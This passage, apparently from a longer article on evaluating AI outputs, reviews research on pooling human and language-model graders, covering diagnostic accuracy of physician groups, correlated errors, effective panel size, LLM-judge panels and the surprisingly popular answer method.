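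Crowds also fell short on political texts. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), who were doctoral students in political science, classified 100 texts from each of 14 studies in the field. They gave the same written rules to 165 crowdworkers and 13 AI models. The crowdworkers agreed with the students substantially less than the models did. The students were not specialists in all 14 topics, so the crowd fell short even of moderately qualified graders.

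The students, crowdworkers and models all tended to disagree on the same texts, and clearer rules raised agreement both among the students and between students and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the rules. When graders split on an item, an evaluator should therefore check the instructions before paying for more or better graders.

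Graders with some training in the subject don't always agree either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students marked whether sentences in TED talks expressed an emotion, a judgment of someone's conduct or an appreciation of a thing. The students had practised for a semester, but pairs who marked the same talk did not reach high agreement. None was a native speaker of English, which may be part of the reason.

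Experts and general readers can prefer opposite things in fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of short, unlabelled excerpts in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. The 28 experts had trained in creative writing at leading American programmes, and the 516 general readers had been to college. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the published odds ratios imply that experts preferred the writing in the AI excerpt about 27 per cent of the time and general readers about 57 per cent.

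The general readers barely agreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 for the experts. A handful of them would have given an almost arbitrary verdict on any one pair, but polling more would only have confirmed their overall lean towards the AI text. The experts may also have been biased, since they had written the human excerpts, although none of them judged their own work. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) suggests that such splits arise because one type of reader, mostly laypeople, prioritises accessible sentences and a rich vocabulary, while expert readers look for other things.

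Experts and general readers disagreed less when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model further on each author's complete works. Experts then preferred the AI's writing 58 per cent of the time, and general readers preferred it 70 per cent of the time. The extra training removed stylistic habits, such as clichés, that had put off the experts but not the general readers. A crowd may therefore agree with experts about one model's writing but not about another's.

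## Can pooled clinicians replace an individual specialist?

Fluent readers could do most of the labelling tasks in which crowds matched experts, but diagnosing a patient takes years of training, and even good doctors are often wrong. Researchers can also check many diagnoses against a biopsy or later tests instead of another person's opinion. The weaker graders in studies of diagnosis are mostly medical students, junior doctors and doctors from other fields, so they are much closer to moderately qualified graders than online crowdworkers are.

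### Merging ranked lists

A doctor who isn't sure what is wrong with a patient often writes a ranked list of possibilities, called a differential diagnosis. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined doctors' lists using a "1/n rule". The first diagnosis on a list scores 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Adding up the points for each diagnosis across all the lists produces a ranked list for the group. An ordinary majority vote would use only the first entry on each list.

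Suppose three doctors assess the same patient, who has chest pain and is short of breath.

| | First (1 point) | Second (1/2 point) | Third (1/3 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung | Heart attack |
| Doctor B | Heart attack | Blood clot in the lung | Pneumonia |
| Doctor C | Inflammation around the heart | Blood clot in the lung | (none) |

The blood clot has the most points, 1.5, although no doctor put it first. Pneumonia and heart attack have 1.33 points each, and inflammation has 1. A vote on first choices would have been a three-way tie. A rule that divides by the square of the rank would put the clot last, with 0.75 points. In Barnett and colleagues' data, the two rules gave almost the same results, but ignoring rank lowered accuracy. When only the group's top diagnosis counted, groups of nine were right 70.3 per cent of the time with the 1/n rule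 and 62.3 per cent with equal points for every entry.

The data came from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students write up patients from their own practice for others to diagnose. Barnett and colleagues used 1,572 of these teaching cases and 2,069 of the people who tried to solve them. About a fifth were medical students and a fifth were attending physicians, who have finished their training. The rest were doctors still in training.

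In the main analysis, a list counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses matched an answer from the case's author. By that standard, individuals were right on 62.5 per cent of cases, pairs on 75.0 per cent, groups of five on 80.3 per cent and groups of nine on 85.6 per cent. Groups of nine with no attending physicians reached 82.1 per cent, and the difference could have been due to chance.

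Giving credit for any of three diagnoses probably favours groups, because a merged list usually has three chances to be right and a person who names one diagnosis has only one. But groups also did better on the strictest test, in which each person contributed one diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted. On that test, groups of nine were 19.7 percentage points more accurate than individuals. An evaluator who needs a single verdict should still expect accuracy nearer 70 per cent than 86.

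Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) raised another objection in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*. When Barnett and colleagues matched the answers by hand, they merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not for a wrong one. If the patient had a clot, but one doctor wrote "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction", their points would stay split between two entries, making it easier for the correct diagnosis to outscore them.

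To treat right and wrong answers alike, Kurvers and colleagues wrote software that matches each answer to an entry in a standard catalogue of medical terms. On 1,333 of the same cases, groups still had a large advantage. Individuals were right 46 per cent of the time and groups of ten 76 per cent, again with credit for any of the top three diagnoses.

Both figures were lower than in the hand-matched study, probably because the software accepted only exact matches. For example, it treated "sleep apnea" and "obstructive sleep apnea" as different conditions. It also discarded the 13 per cent of answers it couldn't recognise. Some of the 30-point gain may therefore have come from a second doctor wording the right answer in a way the software could match.

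### Specialists on cases in their own field

Barnett and colleagues also looked at how 54 specialists did on a total of 166 cases from their own fields, such as cardiologists on heart cases. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases correct, of 166 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One non-specialist | 106 | 63.9% |
| One specialist | 110 | 66.3% |
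| Two non-specialists, pooled | 129 | 77.7% |
| Nine non-specialists, pooled | 142 | 85.5% |

A pair of non-specialists clearly beat one specialist. But the specialists solved only four more cases than individual non-specialists did, so the pair had to make up for only a small difference in expertise. With so few cases, the specialists' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 74 per cent.

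Several things could explain why the specialists did little better than anyone else. Each case came with the history, examination and test results already written out, so a specialist got no credit for knowing what to ask or which test to order. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may have carried the wrong specialty label. Kurvers and colleagues add that the website's screening may have removed very difficult or rare cases, where a specialist should help most. Two non-specialists may therefore not be able to replace a specialist on AI answers where the specialist's advantage is larger.

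The specialists' answers were also not pooled. Pooling with one partner raised a non-specialist's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. If a second specialist had added as much, a pair of specialists would have been correct about 80 per cent of the time. At the prices in the lamotrigine example, one specialist costs as much as four non-specialists, and on these cases the four would be more accurate. These data don't show whether twelve non-specialists would also beat three specialists.

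### Skin lesions and the meaning of "non-expert"

*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) found that eight non-experts together were as accurate as one expert. In an online game, players sorted magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven categories, three of them malignant. They had at most 25 seconds per photograph and usually took less than five. The group's verdict was the most common answer.

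| Who made the diagnosis | Right category | Malignant lesions recognised as malignant | Benign lesions recognised as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-expert | 58.6% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
| Eight non-experts, pooled | 68.5% | 76.9% | 80.1% |
| One expert | 68.4% | 74.0% | 85.8% |

Many of these "non-experts" were dermatologists. Rinner and colleagues counted players as experts only if they had used a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used to take these photographs, for more than ten years. Only 37 of the players in the analysis met that standard, and the other 1,208 were classed as non-experts. Of the people who registered for the game, 44 per cent were board-certified dermatologists and another 26 per cent were training to be, so most of the dermatologists who played must have been classed as non-experts. The result is therefore better evidence about replacing a very experienced dermatologist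 with eight less experienced ones than about replacing her with eight nurses.

The pool of eight non-experts matched the expert's accuracy but made a different mix of mistakes. It had slightly higher sensitivity (the share of malignant lesions recognised) but clearly lower specificity (the share of benign lesions recognised). At the same rates, among 1,000 lesions of which 50 are malignant, the pool would find about 38 cancers and the expert 37, but the pool would raise 189 false alarms and the expert 135. (Malignant lesions made up 40 per cent of each round of the game, so both might raise fewer alarms in a clinic.) Similarly, an evaluator who replaces an expert with an equally accurate pool may reject many more sound AI answers.

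The number of non-experts needed to match an expert varied between diseases, as it had between emotions in the headline experiment. Three were enough for melanoma, the most dangerous of the seven categories, but one group of common harmless growths required seven non-experts. Rinner and colleagues couldn't test panels of experts because too few experts had seen each photograph.

Pooling also helped much less than it would have if the players' errors had been independent. If each player had a 58.6 per cent chance of being right on every photograph, and wrong answers fell evenly over the other six categories, the most common of eight answers would be right about 94 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 68.5 per cent, so on some photographs many players must have been wrong together.

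*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis with and without AI assistance, measured this loss directly. Without AI, individual participants were right 67.8 per cent of the time, and simulated committees reached 70.5 per cent by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6 per cent, so voting achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

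### Pools made up of specialists

Specialists benefit from pooling too. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) studied 101 American radiologists who had independently read a set of 182 mammograms and decided, for each one, whether to call the woman back for more tests. On average, a single radiologist called back 76.2 per cent of the women who had cancer and 33.6 per cent of those who didn't.

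Wolf and colleagues drew random groups of up to fifteen radiologists and combined their decisions on mammograms. One method was a majority vote. Another was a quorum rule, under which a woman is called back if the share of radiologists in favour reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The researchers chose the threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half.

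With a suitable threshold, groups of five radiologists found 86.1 per cent of the cancers and raised about as many false alarms as one radiologist. With a higher threshold, they found about as many cancers as one radiologist but called back only 22.6 per cent of the healthy women. Groups also outperformed their best member, and adding radiologists beyond about nine improved the results little.

Quorums could also help correct a pool that raises too many false alarms. Rinner and colleagues' non-experts might have come closer to the expert's specificity if calling a lesion malignant had required more than the largest share of votes.

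### When a group beats its best member

Groups don't always outperform their best member. A 2016 study led by Ralf Kurvers examined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* reports that a group could do better than its best doctor only if its members were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, combining their diagnoses was worse than relying on the best doctor. This held for different group sizes and regardless of how accurate the best doctor was.

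Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, confirmed the pattern with images of the lower spine and put a number on it. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists had judged whether each of 300 X-rays showed a serious abnormality. Another fourteen had judged sets of 100 MRI scans. The researchers scored each rater with Youden's index,

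$$J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1,$$

which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for someone whose verdicts carry no information. They used 70 per cent of the images to find the best rater in every possible group of three and to measure how far the three differed. Then they used the other 30 per cent to compare that rater with the group's majority vote.

The majority tended to beat the best rater when the average gap between two members' scores was below 0.17, and to do worse when it was above that. Three raters with scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45 would be almost at the limit, since the gaps between them are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. For the X-rays, each 0.10 increase in the average gap worsened the group's result by about 0.08 relative to its best member. For the MRI scans, the loss was about twice as large, although the reference answers there were other experts' opinions.

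The observed limit is close to what the arithmetic for independent graders would predict. If an expert is right 85 per cent of the time on both normal and abnormal images, two partners with the same accuracy as each other improve on her verdict only if each is right more than 70.4 per cent of the time. At that point the average gap in Youden's index is 0.195. The observed limit may be a little lower because shared errors would make it harder for the partners to help her.

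The condition compares a group with its own best member, so it doesn't rule out replacing an outside specialist with a pool. It matters more for mixed panels, and only if the evaluator knows which member is best. Kurvers and colleagues had 210 X-rays per rater to identify the best member. Without such a record, they recommend pooling, because groups still beat their average member.

### Cases that most doctors get wrong

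Pooling worked less well when general practitioners had to gather the facts themselves. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) reanalysed two British experiments, taking the most common diagnosis as the group's answer. In one experiment, doctors worked through nine written cases on a screen. In the other, 30 doctors interviewed actors playing patients, with twelve cases in all.

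On the nine written cases, a single unassisted doctor was right 63 per cent of the time, and pooling raised accuracy on eight. On the twelve cases with actors, a single doctor was right 48 per cent of the time, and pooling lowered accuracy on five. Pooling still raised average accuracy in both experiments, as it can in any batch that mixes easy and hard items.

These experiments didn't include specialists, but the five cases where pooling backfired show why someone might still need one. (Following the group's most senior doctor didn't help either, and generally lowered accuracy.)

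In the actor experiment, a software tool that listed possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation improved accuracy more than pooling did. A single doctor with the list was right 57 per cent of the time, and even the largest groups without it only came close to that. Pooling also helped doctors more when they had the list, and it lowered accuracy on only two of the twelve cases. For difficult AI outputs, giving each grader a checklist of likely faults might similarly help more than hiring more graders.

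### Groups of doctors and language models

If doctors tend to make the same mistakes, a different kind of grader may be more useful than another doctor. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, using 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project and 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians. The study weighted each list by how accurate its source had been on a separate part of the data, with an individual weight for each model and one shared weight for all physicians.

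Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five models combined beat 85 per cent of physicians on the cases those physicians had solved. Groups that included both models and physicians still did best. Adding either of the two strongest models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Physicians could improve on stronger models because they made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases. When a physician missed the correct diagnosis, a model listed it 31 to 51 per cent of the time.

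Pooling models' answers can also correct individual errors. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports that single models had the right diagnosis in their top five 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent for merged lists from three models. The models in Zöller and colleagues' study date from 2023 and early 2024, so physicians may have less to add to newer ones. But Zöller and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluator should choose an additional grader partly for making different mistakes from the rest of the panel.

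### Evidence from real patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, stored images or actors. In *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019) reviewed research up to August 2017 and found 15 studies that combined medical opinions on particular cases. They left out radiology and pathology, where the task is often just to spot something in an image. Eight of the studies used real patients' cases, but none reported how the combined opinion affected anyone's care.

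Some later research has come closer to clinical practice. In their 2023 paper on automated pooling, Kurvers and colleagues cite a plan, published in 2019, for a randomised trial in primary and urgent care, and a 2022 comparison of individual and pooled recommendations for patients referred to specialists. They note that the 2022 study's method couldn't identify synonyms automatically, which could make a pool look worse by splitting support for the same answer. In 2024, Blanchard and colleagues were still calling for tests on real-world data.

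These simulations also leave out harms that can arise in real consultations. Blanchard and colleagues point out that asking several doctors takes time, during which a patient may get worse. Some wrong diagnoses are also more harmful than others. Mistaking a clot in the lung for pneumonia leads to unnecessary antibiotics and possibly to harmful limits on fluids, while mistaking it for a heart attack can still lead to clot-dissolving treatment that helps. A pool could therefore make fewer mistakes than a specialist but do more harm, which simple accuracy scores don't measure.

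Researchers could compare panels of experts and non-experts without a clinical trial. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining independent human and AI judgments, describes data from 504 video clips of colonoscopies. Ten experts and eleven non-experts diagnosed the lesion in every clip, and laboratory examination of the tissue provided the reference diagnoses. Researchers could use such data to compare three experts with as many non-experts as could be hired for the same money, and check whether the two panels misdiagnose the same lesions.

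## What happens when graders share the same mistake?

Shared errors greatly reduced what players of the skin-lesion game gained from pooling their answers. An evaluator can calculate this loss, which mostly affects large panels of cheap graders.

### The error that pooling leaves

Take again the graders who estimate what percentage of the citations in an AI-written report support the claims attached to them. Over many reports, their estimates are too high by $b$ points on average, and each grader's errors vary around that average with variance $\sigma^2$. If any two graders' errors have correlation $\rho$, each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs adds $2\rho\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum. Dividing by $n^2$ and adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the panel's mean:

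$$E[(\bar X-Y)^2]=b^2+\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. The term $b^2$ comes from a constant bias, such as leniency towards every report. The term $\rho\sigma^2$ comes from mistakes that graders share on particular reports, for instance when a citation to a famous journal makes most of them assume the article supports the claim.

In the earlier example, an expert typically missed by 4 points and a weaker grader by 12, and nine unbiased, independent graders matched the expert. If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the shared part of their squared error, which averaging can't remove, is 36, while the expert's total squared error is 16. Even the average of a thousand graders would typically miss by 6 points. With a correlation of 0.05, sixteen graders would be enough to match the expert, but above about 0.11, no number of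 graders would be enough.

An evaluator can remove a constant bias by measuring it on reports with known answers and subtracting it from every score. Mistakes that graders share on particular reports vary in size and direction from report to report, so subtracting one number from every score won't remove them.

### The effective number of graders

Leaving constant bias aside, the mean of $n$ correlated graders varies as much as the mean of a smaller number of independent ones:

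$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.25 count as $9/(1+8\times0.25)=3$ independent graders. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation, so no panel with this correlation can count as more than four.

| Graders hired | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.10 | If ρ = 0.25 | If ρ = 0.40 |
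|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

Experts share mistakes too, but this reduces the effective size of a small panel less. If the correlation between graders' errors were 0.25, the three neurologists in the lamotrigine example would count as two independent graders, and the twelve moderately qualified graders would count as 3.2. The cheaper panel has four times as many people, but its effective number is only 1.6 times as large.

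Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very quickly.

The effective number describes how much an average varies, so it can mislead an evaluator who takes a majority vote. For a vote, the important figure is the share of items that most graders get wrong. In the batch of 80 easy and 20 hard answers, the difference in difficulty alone gives graders' errors a correlation of 0.19. In the batch of 60 easy and 40 hard answers, the correlation is 0.17, which looks slightly better, but the majority vote of a very large panel is right on only 60 answers, compared with 80 in the first batch.

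### Where shared errors come from

In the lamotrigine example, graders made the same mistake because they had the same training. A misleading cue can also lead people to the same mistake, even if they have little else in common. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for data that people and AI models label together, lists response length and presentation order among the things that sway language models as graders.

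People tend to judge a text by its average quality rather than its worst error, which could easily have let the faulty lamotrigine answer through, since everything in it except the dose was right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models score every sentence, then compared the human verdicts with each summary's average score and its lowest score. On two collections, the human verdicts followed the average more closely for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

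In one collection of summaries, among the clearer cases, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 14 per cent of the summaries that people had passed. A human reviewer reread 27 of the flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 24, compared with 37 of 51 in the other three collections combined. Each summary had only one human verdict, so we can't tell how many members of a panel would have missed each error. But graders who all judge by overall impression would tend to pass the same summaries. Asking them to judge each sentence should reduce this problem.

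Shared background beliefs can also push everyone's estimates the same way. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Before the students saw anyone else's answers, their median guess was too low on all six questions, by less than 1 per cent on one and by between 14 and 61 per cent on the rest.

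### Seeing one another's answers

Lorenz and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when people learn what others think. The students worked in twelve groups of twelve, sat in separate cubicles and gave five estimates in a row for each question. On two questions they saw no one else's estimates between rounds, on two they saw the group's average, and on two they saw every member's estimates. The researchers paid them for accuracy in every round, so nobody earned more by conforming.

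When students could see other estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's pooled estimate barely improved. The students nevertheless became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues connect the result with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

$$(\bar x-Y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-Y)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the variance of their estimates around the group's mean. Suppose that 76 per cent of a report's citations hold up, and three graders estimate 60, 70 and 80. If they compare notes and move to 68, 70 and 72, their average squared error falls from 103 to 39. But their diversity falls by the same amount, and their mean is still 70, so the group's squared error is still 36.

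The true figure was inside the graders' range before they compared notes and is now outside it. An evaluator who took the narrower range as a sign of precision would be more confident but no closer to the truth. In the experiment, social influence also shifted the groups' estimates so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of their range.

Whether influence does harm depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and how far a few people dominate the exchange. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people in total. The danger is greatest when a crowd already leans the wrong way. In that case, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people move towards the more common answers, and the group seems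 to agree on something that may be far from the truth. An evaluator seldom knows in advance which way a panel leans, so it is safer to collect every verdict before graders see anyone else's.

### Panels of language models

Evaluators increasingly use several language models as graders in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they had to choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the reference answer.

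Kohli marked each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if correct. He then correlated these records for all 36 pairs of models and put the average correlation into the formula for the effective number. On MNLI the average was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the exercise on the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

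| Dataset | Accuracy of nine models' vote | Accuracy of the best of the nine | Effective number of the nine | Effective number of the 32 | Random human labels per item that match the 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Li and colleagues' panel had more than three times as many models as Kohli's panel of nine, but it didn't produce a larger number of effective votes. Li and colleagues' figures imply an average correlation between 0.43 and 0.49, which is higher than among Kohli's models on every dataset. The correlation may be higher partly because the larger panel had up to five models from one company.

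Shared mistakes made majority voting much less accurate. On MNLI, the majority vote of nine models was right 72 per cent of the time. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent if they had erred independently on items of the same difficulty. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

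Some of those errors may be defensible, because the reference answer was only the most popular label. On the 51 items that every model got wrong, an average of 35 in 100 people had chosen the panel's answer. But the correlation doesn't depend on this kind of reference. Kohli also tested the nine models on RewardBench, a set of paired AI replies with a fixed correct choice, and their effective number was again 2.0.

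People seem to share fewer mistakes than the models on the same items. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from those given by a hundred people, and estimated that ten people count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent graders. However, Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct, which hides the mistakes that most people shared. If a trick question fooled 80 of the hundred people and none of the models, the record would show 20 people and all nine models making a mistake. The random draws also ignored similarities between particular people, such as having gone to the same school. So the comparison can't establish that human graders share fewer actual mistakes.

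The last column of the table instead shows how well the models reproduced the split among the hundred people's labels on each item. Li and colleagues calculated how many randomly drawn human labels per item would reproduce that split as well as the 32 models' votes did. The answer was between two and four, and an unlimited number of similar models would still have matched no more than four. On a fourth dataset, where the task was to judge whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 models matched about 1.5 people.

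This is strong evidence for asking people when an evaluator wants to know what people think, since a few members of the right population are as informative as dozens of models. It is not evidence that those people are more often right on questions of fact. The "human equivalent" also depends on what the researcher compares. When Li and colleagues measured how varied the models' departures from the human split were, ignoring their size, the same 32 models were equivalent to between 4.2 and 6.5 people.

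### Measuring shared error

To estimate $\rho$ for a human panel, an evaluator can give all the graders the same items with known answers and mark each verdict right or wrong. If two graders are wrong on shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the items, and both are wrong on a share $q_{12}$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\phi=\frac{q_{12}-q_1q_2}{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}}.$$

Suppose two nurses are each wrong on 30 answers in 100. If they erred independently, both would be wrong on about 9. If both are wrong on 16, the correlation between their errors is $(0.16-0.09)/0.21$, or 0.33. The $\rho$ in the formula is the average of this correlation over all pairs of graders. For numerical scores, the evaluator subtracts the true value from each score and correlates the resulting errors. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so a trial with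 a few dozen gives only a rough estimate.

It helps to calculate the correlation between graders' errors separately for faulty and sound answers. Lenient graders make many errors on faulty answers and few on sound ones, so their errors correlate across the whole batch even if they never overlook the same faults for the same reason. The evaluator may be able to correct for leniency by requiring fewer votes to fail an answer, but that won't help with a fault that everyone misses. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) separates correct from incorrect items and finds that ten ratings of an item by the same language model are worth only one to two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, doubling the ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

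Raw agreement is a poor substitute for this calculation. Two graders who are each right 95 per cent of the time and err independently will agree on 90.5 per cent of yes-or-no verdicts, because both are usually right. The two nurses with the correlation of 0.33 would agree on 72 per cent. An evaluator who used agreement as a sign of shared error would wrongly suspect the first pair. Agreement can also understate the problem when there are more than two options, since the same misleading feature can lead graders to different wrong answers. Kohli's nine models had moderate agreement by the usual standards, yet they counted as barely more than two.

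Using agreement to decide which graders to trust can mislead when many of them share the same mistakes. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) collected answers from thirteen AI agents built on five underlying models. On a set of exam-style questions, the largest group was six agents that shared one weak model and scored between 43 and 49 per cent. Methods that infer reliability from agreement ranked this group as the most reliable. Looking for shared errors didn't help either, because the group's answers shaped the estimate of the truth, which made its errors look correct.

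Counting each group of similar agents as roughly one vote raised accuracy on 160 of these questions from 62.4 to 71.6 per cent. But across 2,852 smaller panels, this method helped when the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without known answers. On three of the four question sets, using 20 known answers to pick the single best agent was more accurate than every pooling method she tested.

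### Recruiting graders who err differently

When graders' errors are correlated, changing who is on the panel can help more than adding graders. Suppose twelve equally accurate nurses from the same course have errors with a correlation of 0.4, so that together they count as 2.2 independent graders. Hiring twelve more raises this only to 2.4. Suppose the evaluator instead replaces six of the original nurses with equally accurate pharmacy graduates, whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with one another's but only 0.1 with the nurses'. The average correlation falls to 0.24, and the panel counts as 3.3 independent graders, with no extra cost except any difference in pay.

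The closest measurements come from language models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Kohli's results show why an evaluator should check graders' errors and not just their backgrounds. Models from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the seven counted as 1.9 independent models, slightly fewer than an average set of seven from his models, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Two graders with different degrees may likewise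 have learned the same rule from the same textbook.

Choosing graders for their individual accuracy alone can waste money. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases, they found a swap that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and made the panel's errors more varied. The models they removed had ranked among the top six individually, and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower out of 32. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. Because they considered only swaps that improved accuracy, the results also don't justify adding a grader only because its errors are different.

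### When every grader is wrong

Better ways of combining verdicts can recover some of the accuracy lost to shared error. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case in which every grader is right more often than not, but a rule that assumes the graders are independent keeps making errors however many of them vote. In the same case, a rule that accounts for how the graders influence or resemble one another becomes almost perfect. The graders agree to different degrees depending on which answer is correct, so this rule can use the pattern of agreement as evidence about the answer.

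Weighting graders differently may do little to correct shared errors on real panels. Kohli tried two standard weighting methods and recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even though one method could use the correct answers to set its weights. A third method recovered 21 per cent on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

When all the graders make the same mistake, the evaluator has no dissenting verdict to examine that might deserve more weight. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and wrong on 29 of them. The vote counts for those 29 were identical to the counts for the 290 they got right. To find such errors, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a laboratory result, the source document or the advice of a pharmacist who knows how valproate affects lamotrigine.

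## Can a correct minority be recovered from a mistaken majority?

In the lamotrigine example, nine of the twelve graders learned the standard schedule but not the exception, which leaves three who might flag the dose as unsafe. A majority vote discards their verdicts, and the evaluator can't tell from the votes alone whether the three are right or mistaken. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes distinguishing the two cases by also asking everyone to predict how the others will answer.

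### The surprisingly popular answer

Each person answers the question and estimates what percentage of the others will give each answer. The evaluator averages the estimates, compares the averages with the actual votes, and picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted. This "surprisingly popular" answer can win even if only a minority chose it.

Prelec and colleagues' main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most of the people they asked said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

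To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues treat people's answers as tosses of one of two biased coins. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent would if it were. A majority says yes in either case, so only the size of the majority indicates which case is true. People know both percentages but aren't certain which one applies, so everyone predicts a figure between the two. The actual figure is 60 per cent, so fewer people say yes than predicted.

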